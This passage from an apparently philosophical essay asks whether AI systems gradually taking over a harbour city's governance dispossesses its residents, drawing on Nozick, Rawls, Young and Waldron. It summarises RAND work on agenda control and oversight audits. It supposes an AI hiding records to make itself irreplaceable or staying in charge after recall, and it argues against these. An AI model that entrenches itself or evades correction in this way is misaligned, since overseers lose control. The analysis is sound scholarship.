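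A city could make the same mistake with AI. Its contract for the berth schedule might expire unnoticed while the software kept running. Or a system permitted to schedule ships might start setting port fees too, and the council might notice and not object. In the harbour city, the supplier stayed on after the council's six months' notice ended, so it may briefly have run the port without permission. The council then gave in and let the notice lapse, which apparently renewed the permission and so may have protected the city's title.

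The comparison with land has limits, and most of them favour the residents. Many American states do not let anyone acquire government land by adverse possession, because the public should not lose its property through an official's carelessness. Between countries, regular protest can defeat a claim based on long possession. In the Chamizal arbitration of 1911, the United States claimed land near El Paso that had ended up on its side of the Rio Grande after the river shifted. The arbitrators rejected its argument from long possession because Mexico had kept objecting, and they did not blame Mexico for failing to take the land back by force. A city that voted in a referendum to end an arrangement would have objected clearly enough, even if it could not carry out the result.

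Secrecy would also count against the AI's claim to control. Residents cannot object to a decision they have no way of discovering, so if a system secretly set the order in which families got school places, the years it spent doing so should not count towards any title.

### When objecting can no longer work

Rules that count silence against people generally assume that they could have spoken. The maxim in the Preah Vihear case states this condition expressly, and in England the time limit for recovering land generally does not start while the claimant is a child. Anyone who wants to count the harbour residents' silence against them therefore needs to know how long they could still object effectively.

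Moon and Boudreaux, of the American policy research organisation RAND, propose ways to track this in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026). Their model comes from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle an outcome together, and minimal if losing any one member would end that power. On a council of seven that decides by simple majority, any four members form a minimal decisive coalition, and there are 35 such coalitions.

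The model has three measures, which are how decisive coalitions are distributed, how many members the minimal ones need, and who those members are. It also describes three ways in which people can lose influence, and a council of seven can illustrate them all:

- *Human disenfranchisement.* If automation reduces the council to five people, three can decide, and the number of minimal coalitions falls from 35 to 10.
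- *AI enfranchisement.* If AI systems take four of the seven seats, there are still 35 minimal coalitions, but none is entirely human and one is entirely made up of machines.
- *Agenda control.* All seven members are human, but an AI system decides which proposals they see.

Boudreaux explains in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that agenda control would be almost invisible, because people would not know about the options the system left out. It is also the hardest to measure. If the harbour's software shows the council only three of twelve possible berth schedules, any four councillors can still choose among the three. A count of coalitions would show the loss of control only if it included the other nine schedules.

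In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything. The same is true of a human jury that must be unanimous, since only all twelve jurors together can reach a verdict. Showing that people have lost control therefore requires looking at who is in the coalitions as well as how many there are.

Silence is good evidence of acceptance only if people who objected would probably have said so. Suppose half the residents are content, and 98 per cent of those stay silent. If only 20 per cent of the discontented would stay silent, a silent resident has an 83 per cent chance of being content (0.98 ÷ 1.18). If 95 per cent of them would stay silent because objecting would achieve nothing or lose them their credit, the chance is 51 per cent (0.98 ÷ 1.93), barely above the 50 per cent chance for any resident. The percentages are invented, but people do tend to stop complaining when it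 makes no difference. In the model, human objections cannot change an outcome once no human belongs to any minimal coalition. Silence may still be weak evidence of acceptance then, because some people protest without hope of success.

Boudreaux suggests monitoring how often people override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide and how many tasks a system handles. Override rates are ambiguous in the same way as silence, because a council that never overrules its scheduling software may be satisfied with it or may no longer be able to recognise a bad schedule. The council could find out by occasionally adding a bad schedule to the real ones and checking whether anyone notices. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend testing whether an organisation could restore human decision-making. In June 2026 RAND was still developing the "agency audits" that would put such ideas into practice.

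A defender can reply that the city disabled itself by letting its planners go. The International Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to Thailand, ruling that a state cannot plead an error that it helped to cause or could have avoided. This argument has some force against the council, which employed the planners, but much less against residents who trusted the council to keep them, and none against those who were children at the time. Residents who knew what was at stake in the fifth year and said nothing have a weaker case, because losing the ability to object later does not erase their earlier silence. But they accepted an arrangement that the council could still end at that time.

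## Whether fair steps can add up to an unjust loss

Suppose everyone in the harbour city chose freely, understood the terms and transferred only what they had a right to transfer. If just steps always lead to just results, nobody could complain about the outcome. But Nozick himself allowed an exception to that rule, and other writers have described more ways innocent choices can produce a result that seems wrong. They disagree about what the losers may demand.

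### The only water hole

The exception comes from Nozick's account of how people first come to own things. Locke thought people could take unowned land by working it, as long as they left "enough and as good" for others, a condition known as the Lockean proviso. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick adopts a weak version, under which taking an unowned thing does not create permanent ownership if it leaves those who can no longer use the thing worse off than some baseline.

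A stricter version of the proviso would seem to rule out property. Suppose Zoe finds no land to claim because Yusuf took the last free plot. If losing the chance to claim land makes her worse off in the relevant sense, Yusuf broke the proviso and does not own the plot. But then whoever claimed land just before Yusuf left him with nothing he could rightfully claim, and so broke the proviso too. The same reasoning invalidates every earlier claim, back to the first. Nozick avoids this by not counting the lost chance to claim land. He considers only whether people can no longer freely use what they used before, and whether the benefits of private property make up for that.

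Under this proviso, nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge what he likes for the water. The same limit applies to a man who rightfully owns one of several water holes if the others dry up, even though he has done nothing wrong. Likewise, the owner of an island may not order a castaway back into the sea as a trespasser.

Nozick then extends the proviso to sales. If nobody may take all the drinking water in the world, nobody may buy it all from separate owners either. What he calls the "historical shadow" of the proviso applies to every title, so owners may not sell if the sale would help create a combination of holdings that violates the proviso. Ownership in his theory otherwise includes almost unlimited rights to sell. Cohen, in *Nozick on Appropriation*, concludes from those broad rights that the theory depends heavily on how people first acquire things, since few problems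 can arise once they own them.

Nozick treats the proviso as a limit built into property rights, not as something that overrides them in an emergency. In his view, the owner of the last water hole never had a right to charge thirsty people whatever he liked, so stopping him takes nothing from him. Those who need the water have a claim that is part of the theory of property itself.

### The eighty-first plot

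A series of purchases could work this way in a farming town with 1,000 people and 100 plots of land, each of which can feed 50 people. The town imports no food, so it needs 20 plots to feed itself, and it exports the rest of its crop. Firms run by AI systems start buying plots to cover them with solar panels. They pay well, and every seller is glad to sell.

After 80 purchases, the remaining 20 plots still feed all 1,000 people. The next purchase leaves 19 plots, which feed 950. Fifty people now have nothing to eat, and the money from the sales can only change which 50 go without.

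The 81st contract may be identical to the first, and its seller may be just as willing. Nozick attributes the breach of the proviso to the original claims and all the later transfers taken together, not to this purchase alone, and he would not say that the first farmer had no right to his plot. The buyer then faces strict limits on how it uses the land, and Nozick finds it hard to keep calling it fully the buyer's property. The buyer could put things right by compensating the townspeople, for example by bringing in enough food for 50.

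Splitting the purchases between firms makes no difference. If three firms buy 27 plots each, none of them owns enough to starve anyone, but together they own 81. Nozick writes that owners may not use their holdings to push others below the baseline, whether they act together or independently. So the townspeople don't have to prove a conspiracy, though they still have to work out which firm should give way.

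How many plots the firms can buy before breaking the proviso depends on the baseline, which Nozick leaves for further investigation. Suppose the baseline is a town where nobody owns land and everyone gathers food from all 100 plots. If gathering would feed all 1,000 people, the 81st purchase pushes 50 of them below the baseline. If it would feed only 500, ten farmed plots would feed as many, so the firms could make about 90 purchases before breaking the proviso. That count is only rough because the proviso protects individuals, and one of the first 50 people to go hungry might have been a skilled forager who would have managed well on common land.

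Nozick believed that a free market would not break the proviso. As a buyer collects more of something scarce, the price of the rest rises, and the owners of the last 20 plots would surely notice that the town was running out of food. He imagined an exception, in which a buyer makes secret bids to all the owners at once and each sells believing he can easily buy from someone else. That would have taken a lot of organising in 1974, but AI-run firms could send an offer to all 100 owners in the same second.

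Some libertarians reject the proviso altogether. *Down With the Lockean Proviso* (Kinsella, 2009) highlights a paper by Michael Makovi that draws on two arguments against it. The first is that property exists to reduce conflict over scarce things, and the proviso would increase it. The second is that people establish property when there is no longer enough for everyone, which suggests that a rule requiring them to leave enough would fail just when they most need property. *John Locke*, an essay on Libertarianism.org, argues that Nozick misread Locke and that Locke never said claiming land must not worsen anyone's condition. Without the proviso, the hungry townspeople could appeal to the firms' charity but would have no claim on the land. Few people would accept that result, and Nozick evidently did not.

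### What Barnett said about farmland

In an online discussion, a reader put a similar case to Matthew Barnett, who sees little wrong with AI systems gaining power peacefully. The reader asked what he would think if AI systems broke no laws but left many people unable to provide for themselves, for example by buying up farmland and using it for something else.

Barnett answered that it would be bad if a large fraction of humanity became destitute and died as a result, and equally bad if humans had caused it. He thought the more important question was whether giving AI systems legal rights would make this likely, and he did not think it would. He expected automation to create so much wealth that people could live on dividends, interest, welfare payments, gifts, help from relatives or the sale of their assets. Others would do jobs where customers prefer a human, perhaps childcare.

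This is mostly a prediction, and it may well be right about total wealth, but that does not guarantee that a family without land or shares will get any of it. Barnett calls the outcome bad without saying whether the sales that led to it would be valid. Under Nozick's proviso, the buyers would not fully own the farmland. Barnett's definition of peaceful disempowerment in *The Moral Argument for Giving AIs Autonomy* comes close to a proviso because it rules out an overheated planet, but a definition only determines what an outcome is called and does not give anyone a claim.

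A second objection in the discussion was that, in Barnett's picture, more than 90 per cent of people would rely on welfare or charity and have no bargaining power if the payments stopped. This objection applies even if everyone eats well, and the proviso is a much weaker answer to it.

### Fed but without a say

Suppose the firms buy all 100 plots and deliver better food than the town ever grew, for free. Nobody is below the baseline, so Nozick's proviso is satisfied. The townspeople no longer decide what happens on any of the land around them, but the proviso does not count that as a loss. If the deliveries stopped, they would have a claim to enough food to bring them back to the baseline. Similarly, Nozick's castaway may stay on the island but gets no vote on how the owner runs it.

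Most of what happened in the harbour city therefore falls outside the proviso. Its residents are richer than before. Nozick says that the proviso does not protect a seller from a competitor. It also does not require a medical researcher to sell a drug he has made from easily available chemicals, even if he is the only source, because he has not made the chemicals scarce. A supplier that builds a better scheduling system out of ordinary computers is in much the same position. The proviso would matter more in absolute disempowerment, where people struggle to meet basic needs.

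A critic could still appeal to Nozick's own case that private property leaves people better off, because it includes benefits that have little to do with food. When many separate people control resources, someone with a new idea does not have to persuade one person or a small group to let her try it, and an unpopular worker can look for another employer. These benefits disappear if one owner or a few closely linked systems control everything. The critic could argue that the townspeople have therefore lost part of what was supposed to make up for their lost freedom to use the land.

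This argument probably fails if the owner is rich enough to compensate people for what they lose. Nozick weighs all the benefits of private property against a very low baseline, and he expects people to fall below it only in a catastrophe or on something like a desert island. Free food, medicine and housing could outweigh the loss of a choice of employers. To reach a different result, a critic would have to hold that no amount of goods can make up for lost independence, and Nozick's proviso does not include this condition.

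Under entitlement theory, then, fair steps can add up to dispossession only when they leave people very badly off materially. Anyone who thinks the harbour's prosperous residents have suffered an injustice needs a different theory to support that view.

### The rules of the league

Rawls accepted that each agreement in a long series might be fair on its own, but argued that over time the agreements are still likely to undermine the conditions that make agreements fair. Wealth collects in a few hands, and the children of those who lost out start with worse schools and less political influence, then bargain with people who have far more than they do. He thought Locke's limits on individual transactions were too weak to prevent this and did not secure equal political rights.

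Rawls wanted society to have rules that work like the draft in professional sport, which gives the weakest teams the first choice of new players. Without a draft, a team could use its winnings to sign the best newcomers and dominate the league for decades. Nobody would have cheated, but the games would no longer be worth playing. In society, laws on inheritance and taxes known in advance could do a similar job. Once these are in place, people can trade freely without having to consider how each deal affects everyone else. Such rules preserve what Rawls called "background justice".

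Rawls also rejected Nozick's baseline. He thought nobody could know how well off people would have been without property or government, and that the answer would not matter anyway. So he would give no weight to the fact that the harbour's residents eat better than foragers. He cared whether present institutions treat citizens as free and equal, which includes keeping political rights worth roughly the same to rich and poor. That standard comes much closer to protecting control than the proviso does.

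Rawls's argument fits the harbour imperfectly, because he was worried mainly about some citizens gaining influence over others, whereas in the harbour nearly everyone may have lost influence together. He could answer that a right to vote is worth very little to anybody if the result cannot be carried out.

If Rawls is right, the city has suffered an injustice without being dispossessed. The council should have maintained rules that kept citizens in control of its decisions, and it failed to. But Rawls held that people are entitled to what they earn under the rules in force, so their gains are not stolen even if the rules turn out to be bad. The residents could demand better rules, and the suppliers could not insist that the old ones last forever. But the residents would have to act while the council could still write and enforce rules.

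Libertarians can reply that the teams in a league agreed to the draft when they joined, and can leave if they dislike it, whereas a freight firm never agreed that its success should trigger new restrictions. They can also ask who holds the right to these background conditions, since the first firm to automate took nothing that belonged to anyone else. Rawls answers that people are born into a society and do not join it as a team joins a league, so their agreements cannot be the only test of whether its rules are fair. Libertarians conclude from the same fact that society has no right to impose rules its members never accepted.

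### The railway to Ithaca

The economist Alfred Kahn described a loss that nobody chose and perhaps nobody caused unjustly. According to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), passenger trains were the only reliable way to reach Ithaca, New York, in all weather during the 1950s. They were also slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or plane whenever they could. The railway lost too much revenue to continue the service and ended it in May 1959, to the dismay of commuters. Kahn later named the problem in the title of a paper, *The tyranny of small decisions* (1966).

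Each traveller had decided only how to make one journey, but together their decisions settled whether Ithaca would have a railway. To use invented figures, suppose that 5,000 residents would each pay $40 a year, or $200,000 in total, to know that a train would run in a snowstorm. If the line loses $150,000 a year, keeping it is worth more than it costs. But the railway can charge only those who ride, so the line closes.

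Markets generally offer people small choices of this kind. Living Economics, an economics website that draws on Kahn's paper, argues that only governments can put the large choice to voters, but that they often fail to because of special interests or lack of foresight. In the harbour, many households might have been willing to pay a little each year to keep a few trained planners in case the automated system failed, but their energy and loan contracts gave them no way to express that preference.

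Kahn's case involves a bad outcome but not, by itself, a wrong. The travellers were free to take the train while it ran, but its owners had no duty to keep running it at a loss. The travellers would have a claim only if somebody had promised to preserve the service or had a public duty to do so. The harbour council may have had such a duty, since it was supposed to act for voters and could have asked them whether they wanted to keep the planners.

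A libertarian would add that the residents of Ithaca were free to sell subscriptions and keep the trains going themselves. If too few would have signed up, perhaps they wanted the railway less than their dismay suggested. That is a reasonable suspicion, but it underestimates how hard it is to collect $40 from people who would benefit anyway if their neighbours paid. Kahn was not opposed to markets. The Cato Institute's *Alfred Kahn, 1917-2010* celebrates him as the "father of airline deregulation" for his work as chairman of the federal board that regulated air travel. He thought that markets can fail in a specific way, but he did not conclude that people should stop making such choices for themselves.

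### A thousand harmless torturers

So far, nobody has been at fault merely for contributing to these losses. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues that people are sometimes at fault merely for contributing to a harm, even when each contribution is too small for anyone to notice.

Parfit imagines a thousand torturers, each of whom turns the switch on one victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a difference the victim can feel, but by the end of the day the pain is severe. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thinks it absurd to conclude that the torturers have stopped doing wrong.

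He gives a reason that does not depend on measuring each contribution. Members of a group act wrongly when their acts together cause others to suffer, the suffering would be greatest if all of them acted, and each member knows this and believes that enough of the others will take part.

Parfit also shows why it is risky to reason from one small step to a long series of them. He argues that pain can lessen by amounts too small to notice. In another of his cases, a thousand people each add a pint of water to a cart, to be shared equally among a thousand thirsty men. Once the cart holds a hundred pints, none of the men could notice the effect of one more. If a change nobody can notice could not make thirst less painful, none of the remaining nine hundred pints would bring any relief. A full pint would then relieve a man's thirst no better than a tenth of a pint, which is plainly false. By the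 same reasoning, the harbour's residents could have lost nearly all their influence even if nobody could have noticed the loss in any given month. A defender of the handover can accept this, since he denies that the residents were wronged, not that they lost anything.

Parfit's principle applies only to people who know that they belong to a group whose members together cause harm. A household that renewed its energy contract without reading the notice did not know that it belonged to any group. The first freight firm to automate may also escape blame. Parfit considers a similar case, in which a lone torturer finds victims already in severe pain from natural causes and imperceptibly increases the pain of each. Parfit is inclined to think this man acts wrongly, but admits that many people disagree because the man is not part of a group that does harm together. A firm that automated in the fourth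 year, after watching what had happened to the port, has less of an excuse. So do AI developers who publicly warn about a race but keep racing, if the race does cause the harm they fear.

Even where the principle applies, it establishes a different wrong from dispossession. Parfit was writing about suffering, so someone would first have to show that losing control is a comparable harm to people who remain comfortable. The wrong also wouldn't void any contract. If a man sells the family car out of spite, he may wrong his children, but the buyer still owns the car.

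Libertarians have a good reply to the torture example. Each torturer sends a current through somebody else's body, which violates that person's rights however weak the current is. A firm that buys software doesn't interfere with anything that belongs to its neighbours. On this view, the example shows that small violations of rights add up, not that permissible acts can add up to a violation. The reply is persuasive as long as the purchases didn't infringe any right the residents had. If control of the port belonged to the residents jointly, each step that weakened it might also be a small violation of their rights.

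### Injustice without a culprit

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young agreed with libertarians that it is often pointless to look for a culprit, but she denied that this rules out injustice. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young 2005) uses the clothing industry as an example. Sweatshop workers typically work 10 to 16 hours a day in peak season, and their wages often make up less than 6 per cent of the retail price. Factory owners say that competitors would undercut them if they paid more. The exporters who press them for low prices are under pressure from retailers, whose customers are just buying shirts. One American retailer, J.C. Penney, had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries.

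Young uses the term structural injustice for cases where many people's ordinary actions together put large groups under a systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and use their abilities, while giving other people power over them or an abundance of resources. She describes it as a moral wrong distinct from anything that one person or government does.

Young contrasts two ideas of responsibility. Under the liability model, which courts use, the person who caused a harm is held responsible for it. This model treats the normal state of affairs as acceptable and the harm as a departure from it. Young wanted to keep it for factory bosses who break the law. But structural injustice comes from the normal state of affairs, so she added a social connection model, in which everyone who takes part in the process shares a responsibility to change it. By the harbour's tenth year,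 a child growing up there would regard automated lending as normal, and it would be hard to find fault with it under the liability model.

Young's theory fits the harbour better than the others in one respect, because it covers even a threat of domination that nobody has yet carried out, such as the lending system's power to shut families out. But her definition also seems to require that somebody else gains power or resources. If the port's systems are so entangled that nobody controls them, it may be hard to say who has gained. In a chapter of Browne and McKeown's *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Wolff suggests dropping this requirement, since a structure can leave people severely vulnerable without benefiting anyone to the same degree.

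Wolff also warns against calling every structural harm an injustice. Millions of shoppers who start buying online may ruin thousands of shops, but it is debatable whether they have treated the shopkeepers unjustly. He thinks there has to be a further reason to call a harm unjust, such as harm to people who were already disadvantaged, or the disruption of plans that people had good grounds to make. One of his examples is a family that moves somewhere for its bus service, which then ends at very short notice. In the harbour, a woman who spent four years training as a berth planner because the council said it would always need berth planners would have a complaint of this kind, but a resident who simply preferred the old port would not.

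On Young's account, the residents could have been wronged, but they would not have been dispossessed. She says there is no point in seeking redress from each contributor in proportion to what they did, because nobody can trace those contributions. Instead, she asks the participants to act together to change the process in future. The residents therefore have a reason to call on the suppliers, the freight firms and one another for help, but no right, as the rightful owners of control, to demand it back from any of them.

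Maeve McKeown, in the same collection, distinguishes three kinds of structural injustice, which helps show when someone is to blame after all. The injustice is pure if nobody could have foreseen it and nobody can remedy it, avoidable if powerful agents could foresee and remedy it but fail to, and deliberate if they keep it going because they benefit. In the harbour's first year, the injustice looks pure. By the fifth, the council could probably see that its expertise was disappearing and could still have trained replacements, which would make the injustice avoidable. If a supplier lobbied against the training to protect its contract, the injustice would be deliberate.

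Nozick would not accept the pure kind as injustice. According to *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice*, he limits justice to duties owed to individuals, so an outcome may be terrible without being unjust if nobody has failed in such a duty. He also insisted that there is no social entity with a good of its own, only separate people. This does little to weaken Young's argument, since the people under threat of domination are individuals too. But Nozick and Young do disagree about the limits of justice, and that disagreement affects what anyone may enforce. Mack explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the basic rights in Nozick's theory are negative, meaning they forbid people to do certain things to others but do not require them to help. A libertarian could therefore give money to retrain the harbour's planners, and urge the freight firms to do the same, but would object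 if the city made them pay.

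## What would be owed, and by whom

The remedy that the harbour's residents could demand depends on what went wrong, if anything did. Harrison (2021), in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, separates three remedies that people often confuse. Compensation makes up for a loss and need not involve any wrong, as when an insurer pays a family whose house has flooded. Reparation is what a wrongdoer owes to the people he injured. It can include an apology as well as money, and he owes it even if somebody else has already made good the loss. Restitution, in Harrison's narrow sense, is the return of the thing that somebody wrongfully took, and whoever has it now must return it. If a thief leaves a stolen car with his sister, she must give it back, though she owes no apology for the theft.

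Lawyers also use "restitution" for giving up a gain, which can be due even when nobody has done wrong.

### Matching the remedy to the defect

| What went wrong | How it might happen in the harbour | What is owed | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transfer was void | The council sells the port for good without having the power to | Return of the port | Whoever now holds it |
| The transfer was voidable | A supplier lies to the council to win a contract | Return, if the council cancels in time | The supplier, but usually not a later buyer who knew nothing |
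| The agent ignored a recall | A supplier refuses to leave when its notice runs out | Return on demand | The supplier |
| The owners breached Nozick's proviso | AI-run firms buy the land that feeds the city | Compensation, or limits on how the firms use the land | The firms together |
| The injustice was structural | Many ordinary choices leave residents open to domination | Reform | Everyone who takes part |

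A void transfer never had any legal effect. In the 1980s many British councils made bets on interest rates with banks, and in 1991 the House of Lords ruled that councils had no power to make such contracts. One German bank had paid Islington council £2.5 million in advance and received about £1.35 million back. The courts made Islington repay the rest with interest, although neither side had tricked the other. If the harbour council sold the port outright without the power to do so, the buyer would likewise have to return the port, and the city would have to return the price.

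A voidable transfer is valid until the person entitled to cancel it does so. In January 1960 a man named Caldwell sold his Jaguar to a swindler, whose cheque bounced the next day. Caldwell could not find him, so he asked the police and the Automobile Association to look for the car. The Court of Appeal held that this was enough to cancel the sale, and that a finance company that had later bought the car in good faith did not own it. If Caldwell had done nothing, the company could have kept the car. A council that discovered its supplier's lie would also need to act before someone else bought the business.

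The harbour's actual arrangement was a mandate. Because the council let its notice lapse, the supplier does not have to return anything until the council gives notice again.

Food or better rules could be enough to remedy the last two defects in the table, without restoring control.

### Gains that nobody took wrongfully

In 1841 an English court considered whether a life insurer could recover money it had paid a widow on her husband's policy, forgetting that the policy had lapsed because he missed a premium. The court held that someone who pays money by mistake can recover it, however careless they were, so the widow had no right to the money even though she had done nothing wrong.

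Lawyers call this unjust enrichment. English courts ask whether the defendant gained something, whether the gain came at the claimant's expense, and whether the law recognises a reason to reverse the gain, such as a mistake or a threat. They then consider any defences. A recipient who has honestly changed her position because of the payment, for example by giving much of it to charity, may have to return only what is left.

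This defence helped a London gambling club where a solicitor had lost money he stole from his firm. The club knew nothing of the theft. In 1991 the House of Lords made the club repay the firm what it had won from him, but let it deduct the winnings it had paid him.

Suppose the harbour's contract turned out to be void after the city had paid the supplier £100 million for work worth £90 million. The supplier would have to return about £10 million, because the city cannot give back ten years of berth schedules and must pay what they were worth. So even a void contract might lead to a fairly small repayment.

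Unjust enrichment also applies much better to money than to control. The households got the heating they paid for, so they have no mistaken payment to recover. They lost their say over the city's energy, but the supplier may not have gained it.

A supplier might gain from the city's helplessness in another way. Suppose it charged £10 million a year while the city had its own planners and £14 million once they had retired. The residents might well resent the extra £4 million, but a high price alone is not a reason to reverse a payment. They would need to show something more, such as the kind of pressure the tug's master used when he demanded £1,000 for a rope.

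### What would have happened otherwise

The goal of Nozick's rectification principle is to give people the holdings they would have had without the injustice, which is more ambitious than returning a particular thing. He said it would use the "best estimate of subjunctive information about what would have occurred". Where several outcomes were possible, one could average them, weighted by probability.

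In *Counterfactual justifications of the state*, the philosopher Ralf Bader extends this principle from property to political institutions. He starts from a puzzle in Nozick's book. Nozick judges holdings by what actually happened, but he defends the minimal state with a story about how it could have arisen. Bader answers that the story describes what would have happened if states had not violated anyone's rights. Real states have violated rights, so their actual history cannot justify them. A state can still be legitimate if it matches the one that would have arisen without those violations, just as a person's holdings can be just if they match what she would have had without the theft.

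Bader does not discuss AI, but his test can apply to the harbour. Suppose the council wronged the residents in the fifth year, when it stopped training replacement planners, and that average income was 100 before the handover and is 150 now. The figures below are invented estimates of what could have happened if the council had kept training them.

| What could have happened | Chance | Average income | Can the city run its port? |
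|---|---|---|---|
| The training costs little and the port thrives | 50% | 145 | Yes |
| A rival port undercuts the harbour | 30% | 110 | Yes |
| Informed voters decide to stop the training anyway | 20% | 150 | No |

The average income across these outcomes is 135.5 (0.5 × 145 + 0.3 × 110 + 0.2 × 150). The residents actually have 150, so on Nozick's test for holdings the wrong cost them no money on average, although an individual planner may have lost her career. But without the wrong, there is an 80 per cent chance that the city would still be able to run its port. Rectifying its institutions would therefore mean restoring that ability, even though the residents are richer than they would otherwise have been.

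Nobody could really know these percentages. We can estimate fairly well what a port would earn next month with a few more planners. An estimate over ten years depends on which young people would have trained, what rival ports would have done and how the city would have voted. Over fifty years, almost any estimate would be a guess.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has raised a further objection to Nozick's principle, which concerns free choices. Pomona College's course notes *Political Philosophy Fall 2019* (2019) explain it with the example of a slave whose owner never paid him. If he had received his wages, he or his heirs might have invested them well or lost them all, so nobody can say what his estate would be worth today. Later notes from the same course, *Political Philosophy Spring 2021*, add that a choice someone would have made does not create a debt. A man would have paid for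 a singer's performance if he had known how good it was, but he owes her nothing unless he agreed to pay. Similarly, the harbour's voters might have agreed to stop training planners, but they are not bound by a vote that was never held.

Bader thinks these problems are less serious for institutions than for property. Many different starting points may lead to the same kind of state, even if no one can say who would own which house. Institutions can also move gradually towards what justice requires, so a reformer needs only a rough idea of what they should look like. The harbour could start training planners without knowing how many it would otherwise have had.

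But Bader's argument could also help a defender of the handover. Competition between ports may lead nearly every city to automate, whatever its starting point. If the harbour would have lost control even without any wrongdoing, its present arrangements match what would have happened anyway, so they are legitimate by his test despite their history.

A critic's best reply is that Bader's alternative history has to respect everyone's rights. In Nozick's story, the dominant agency compensates the people it disarms because morality requires it to, whether or not it would have chosen to. If the residents had a right to a port that the council could take back, then in every history that respects their rights, the council keeps enough planners to take it back, even if the port earns less. The test therefore cannot show that the handover was legitimate until someone has settled what rights the residents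 had.

### Who would owe

If the AI system that schedules the port's ships did exactly what the council asked, it owes no reparation. It might still have to give up what it holds, for the same reason that Cohen's innocent neighbour has to return the rolling pin. Under present law an AI system cannot own anything, so the duty would fall on the company that owns or operates it. A future system that could own property and understand its duties might also owe reparation, for example if it hid the port's records to make itself irreplaceable.

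The laboratory that trained the model is less directly involved with the harbour than the supplier is. It does not hold the council's authority, so it has none to return, and a large profit elsewhere does not make it liable. It would owe something if it had lied about the model or designed it to be hard to replace. Otherwise, it may share the wider responsibility for reform that Young describes.

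The council has the clearest duty, because it held its powers for the residents and let its own expertise lapse. But paying all the residents would achieve very little, because the money would come mostly from their own taxes. If the city had 60,000 residents, paying each of them £10,000 would cost £600 million. Such a payment could still move money from those who gained most to those who lost, but residents who want to govern their port would benefit more from a planning school.

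The people who delegated the power also have obligations. A principal who dismisses an agent usually has to pay the fees already due and any expenses the agent properly incurred. The voters who want the port back therefore can't expect the supplier to pay for everything. Suppose recovery would cost £35 million for training planners and £15 million for converting records that the supplier deliberately stored in a form only its own system could read. The supplier should pay for the conversion. The city should pay most of the training cost, since it saved money for years by not training anyone.

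National governments might need to pay part of the cost if their policies made it hard for a city to keep human control. They could raise the money by taxing AI companies, which many libertarians would oppose. But Waldron notes in *Supersession* that Nozick himself said nobody could use his theory to condemn a scheme of transfer payments unless it was clear that no past injustice could justify them. A company that cites Nozick against such a tax therefore has to show that no relevant injustice needs correcting.

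### People who agreed

Under an old legal maxim, no injury is done to a person who consents. On this view, a freight firm that freely bought its software, or a voter who supported the council's resolutions, cannot complain about the result.

The maxim is persuasive when someone seeks reparation from the party they made the agreement with. A resident who campaigned for the handover can hardly demand an apology from the supplier for accepting it. But she can ask the council to use the notice clause, because the right to take the port back was part of what she agreed to.

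Something handed over by agreement may also have to be returned. The bank and Islington council both agreed to their bet, but the council still had to return the money because the contract was void. The insurer paid the widow willingly, and its carelessness did not bar it from claiming the money back.

The conditions under which people consent also matter. Bader imagines a dictator who invites his subjects to design a new state but tells them the dictatorship will continue unless they all agree. Even if everyone signs, it is doubtful that their consent fully justifies the result, because the injustice they lived under affected the bargain. The harbour council might face a similar choice after failing to recover its port. Suppose the supplier had hired away the last planners to prevent a recall, then offered a permanent contract. The council might sign because the only alternative was a port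 that nobody could run. The supplier should not be able to rely on a signature it obtained by removing the council's other options.

The supplier would have a better case if the planners had simply grown old and retired. It would also have a strong case if the council had the power to sell the port, understood the permanent terms and could have run the port itself. In that case, the council could not undo the sale merely because it later regretted it.

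### Innocent holders

Suppose the supplier sells its harbour business to a pension fund with no connection to the city. If the original transfer was void, the fund has bought nothing and must try to get its money back from the supplier. If the transfer was only voidable and the council had not cancelled it before the sale, the fund can usually keep what it bought. If the fund bought a contract that the council can end with six months' notice, it could have read that clause, and it loses nothing it was promised when the council gives notice.

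Returning stolen goods is easiest to defend when the holder got them for nothing. If a thief gives Harry a stolen bicycle, Harry can return it and be no worse off than if the theft had never happened. *Political Philosophy Fall 2021*, another set of notes for the Pomona course, points out that this reasoning doesn't extend easily to slavery. The wages that slaveholders stole have passed into the wider economy, where innocent people gave something of value for them. Returning that wealth would leave some of those people with a loss.

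Loewe (2024) argues in *Compensation and Overcoming of Historical Injustice* that anyone correcting a historic injustice must take account of citizens' legitimate expectations. An engineer who moved to the harbour to maintain the port's systems may reasonably expect fair warning before her job ends, but not that the supplier will stay for good, since its contract allowed the council to dismiss it. Her expectations are a reason to return the port carefully, and perhaps to pay her for moving again, but they do not give the supplier title to the port.

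AI systems might have interests of their own in keeping what they hold. If they are minds of the kind Barnett expects, deleting them because a council broke a duty would punish them for something they did not do. But the city could take back the power to decide and keep the scheduling system as an adviser, or let it work elsewhere. The system's interest in keeping that power would not entitle it to do so, just as a regent who enjoys governing and does it well still has to step aside when the young king comes of age.

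A system might also suffer if it lost control of the port. The city should then consider that suffering when planning the change, but it should not treat the system's wish to stay in charge as a right to do so. Otherwise, a company asked to fill an office temporarily could gain a claim to it by training a system that would suffer if removed.

### When circumstances change

Waldron (2004) argues in *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis* that an arrangement which began unjustly can later become just. He imagines several groups on a dry plain, each with its own waterhole. Out of greed, group F forces group G to share G's waterhole, while F keeps its own to itself. This is unjust. Then every waterhole in the area dries up except G's. F's members now need G's water, so they are entitled to share it, and what they were already doing is no longer unjust. In Waldron's terms, circumstances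 have superseded the injustice.

Waldron developed the idea with the taking of Māori land in mind. New Zealand's population is now about twenty times what it was in 1840, most people live in cities, and the descendants of settlers have nowhere else to go. He thinks it implausible that justice would require the same distribution of land now as before the settlers came. Unlike rules that give a possessor title after a set number of years, his thesis depends on changed circumstances rather than elapsed time, so a drought can supersede an injustice within a month.

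The change can even result from the original wrong. Suppose F's invasion left F's people stranded beside G's waterhole, too far from any other waterhole to survive the walk. Waldron holds that G must share with them until they can safely move, above all because their infants did nothing wrong.

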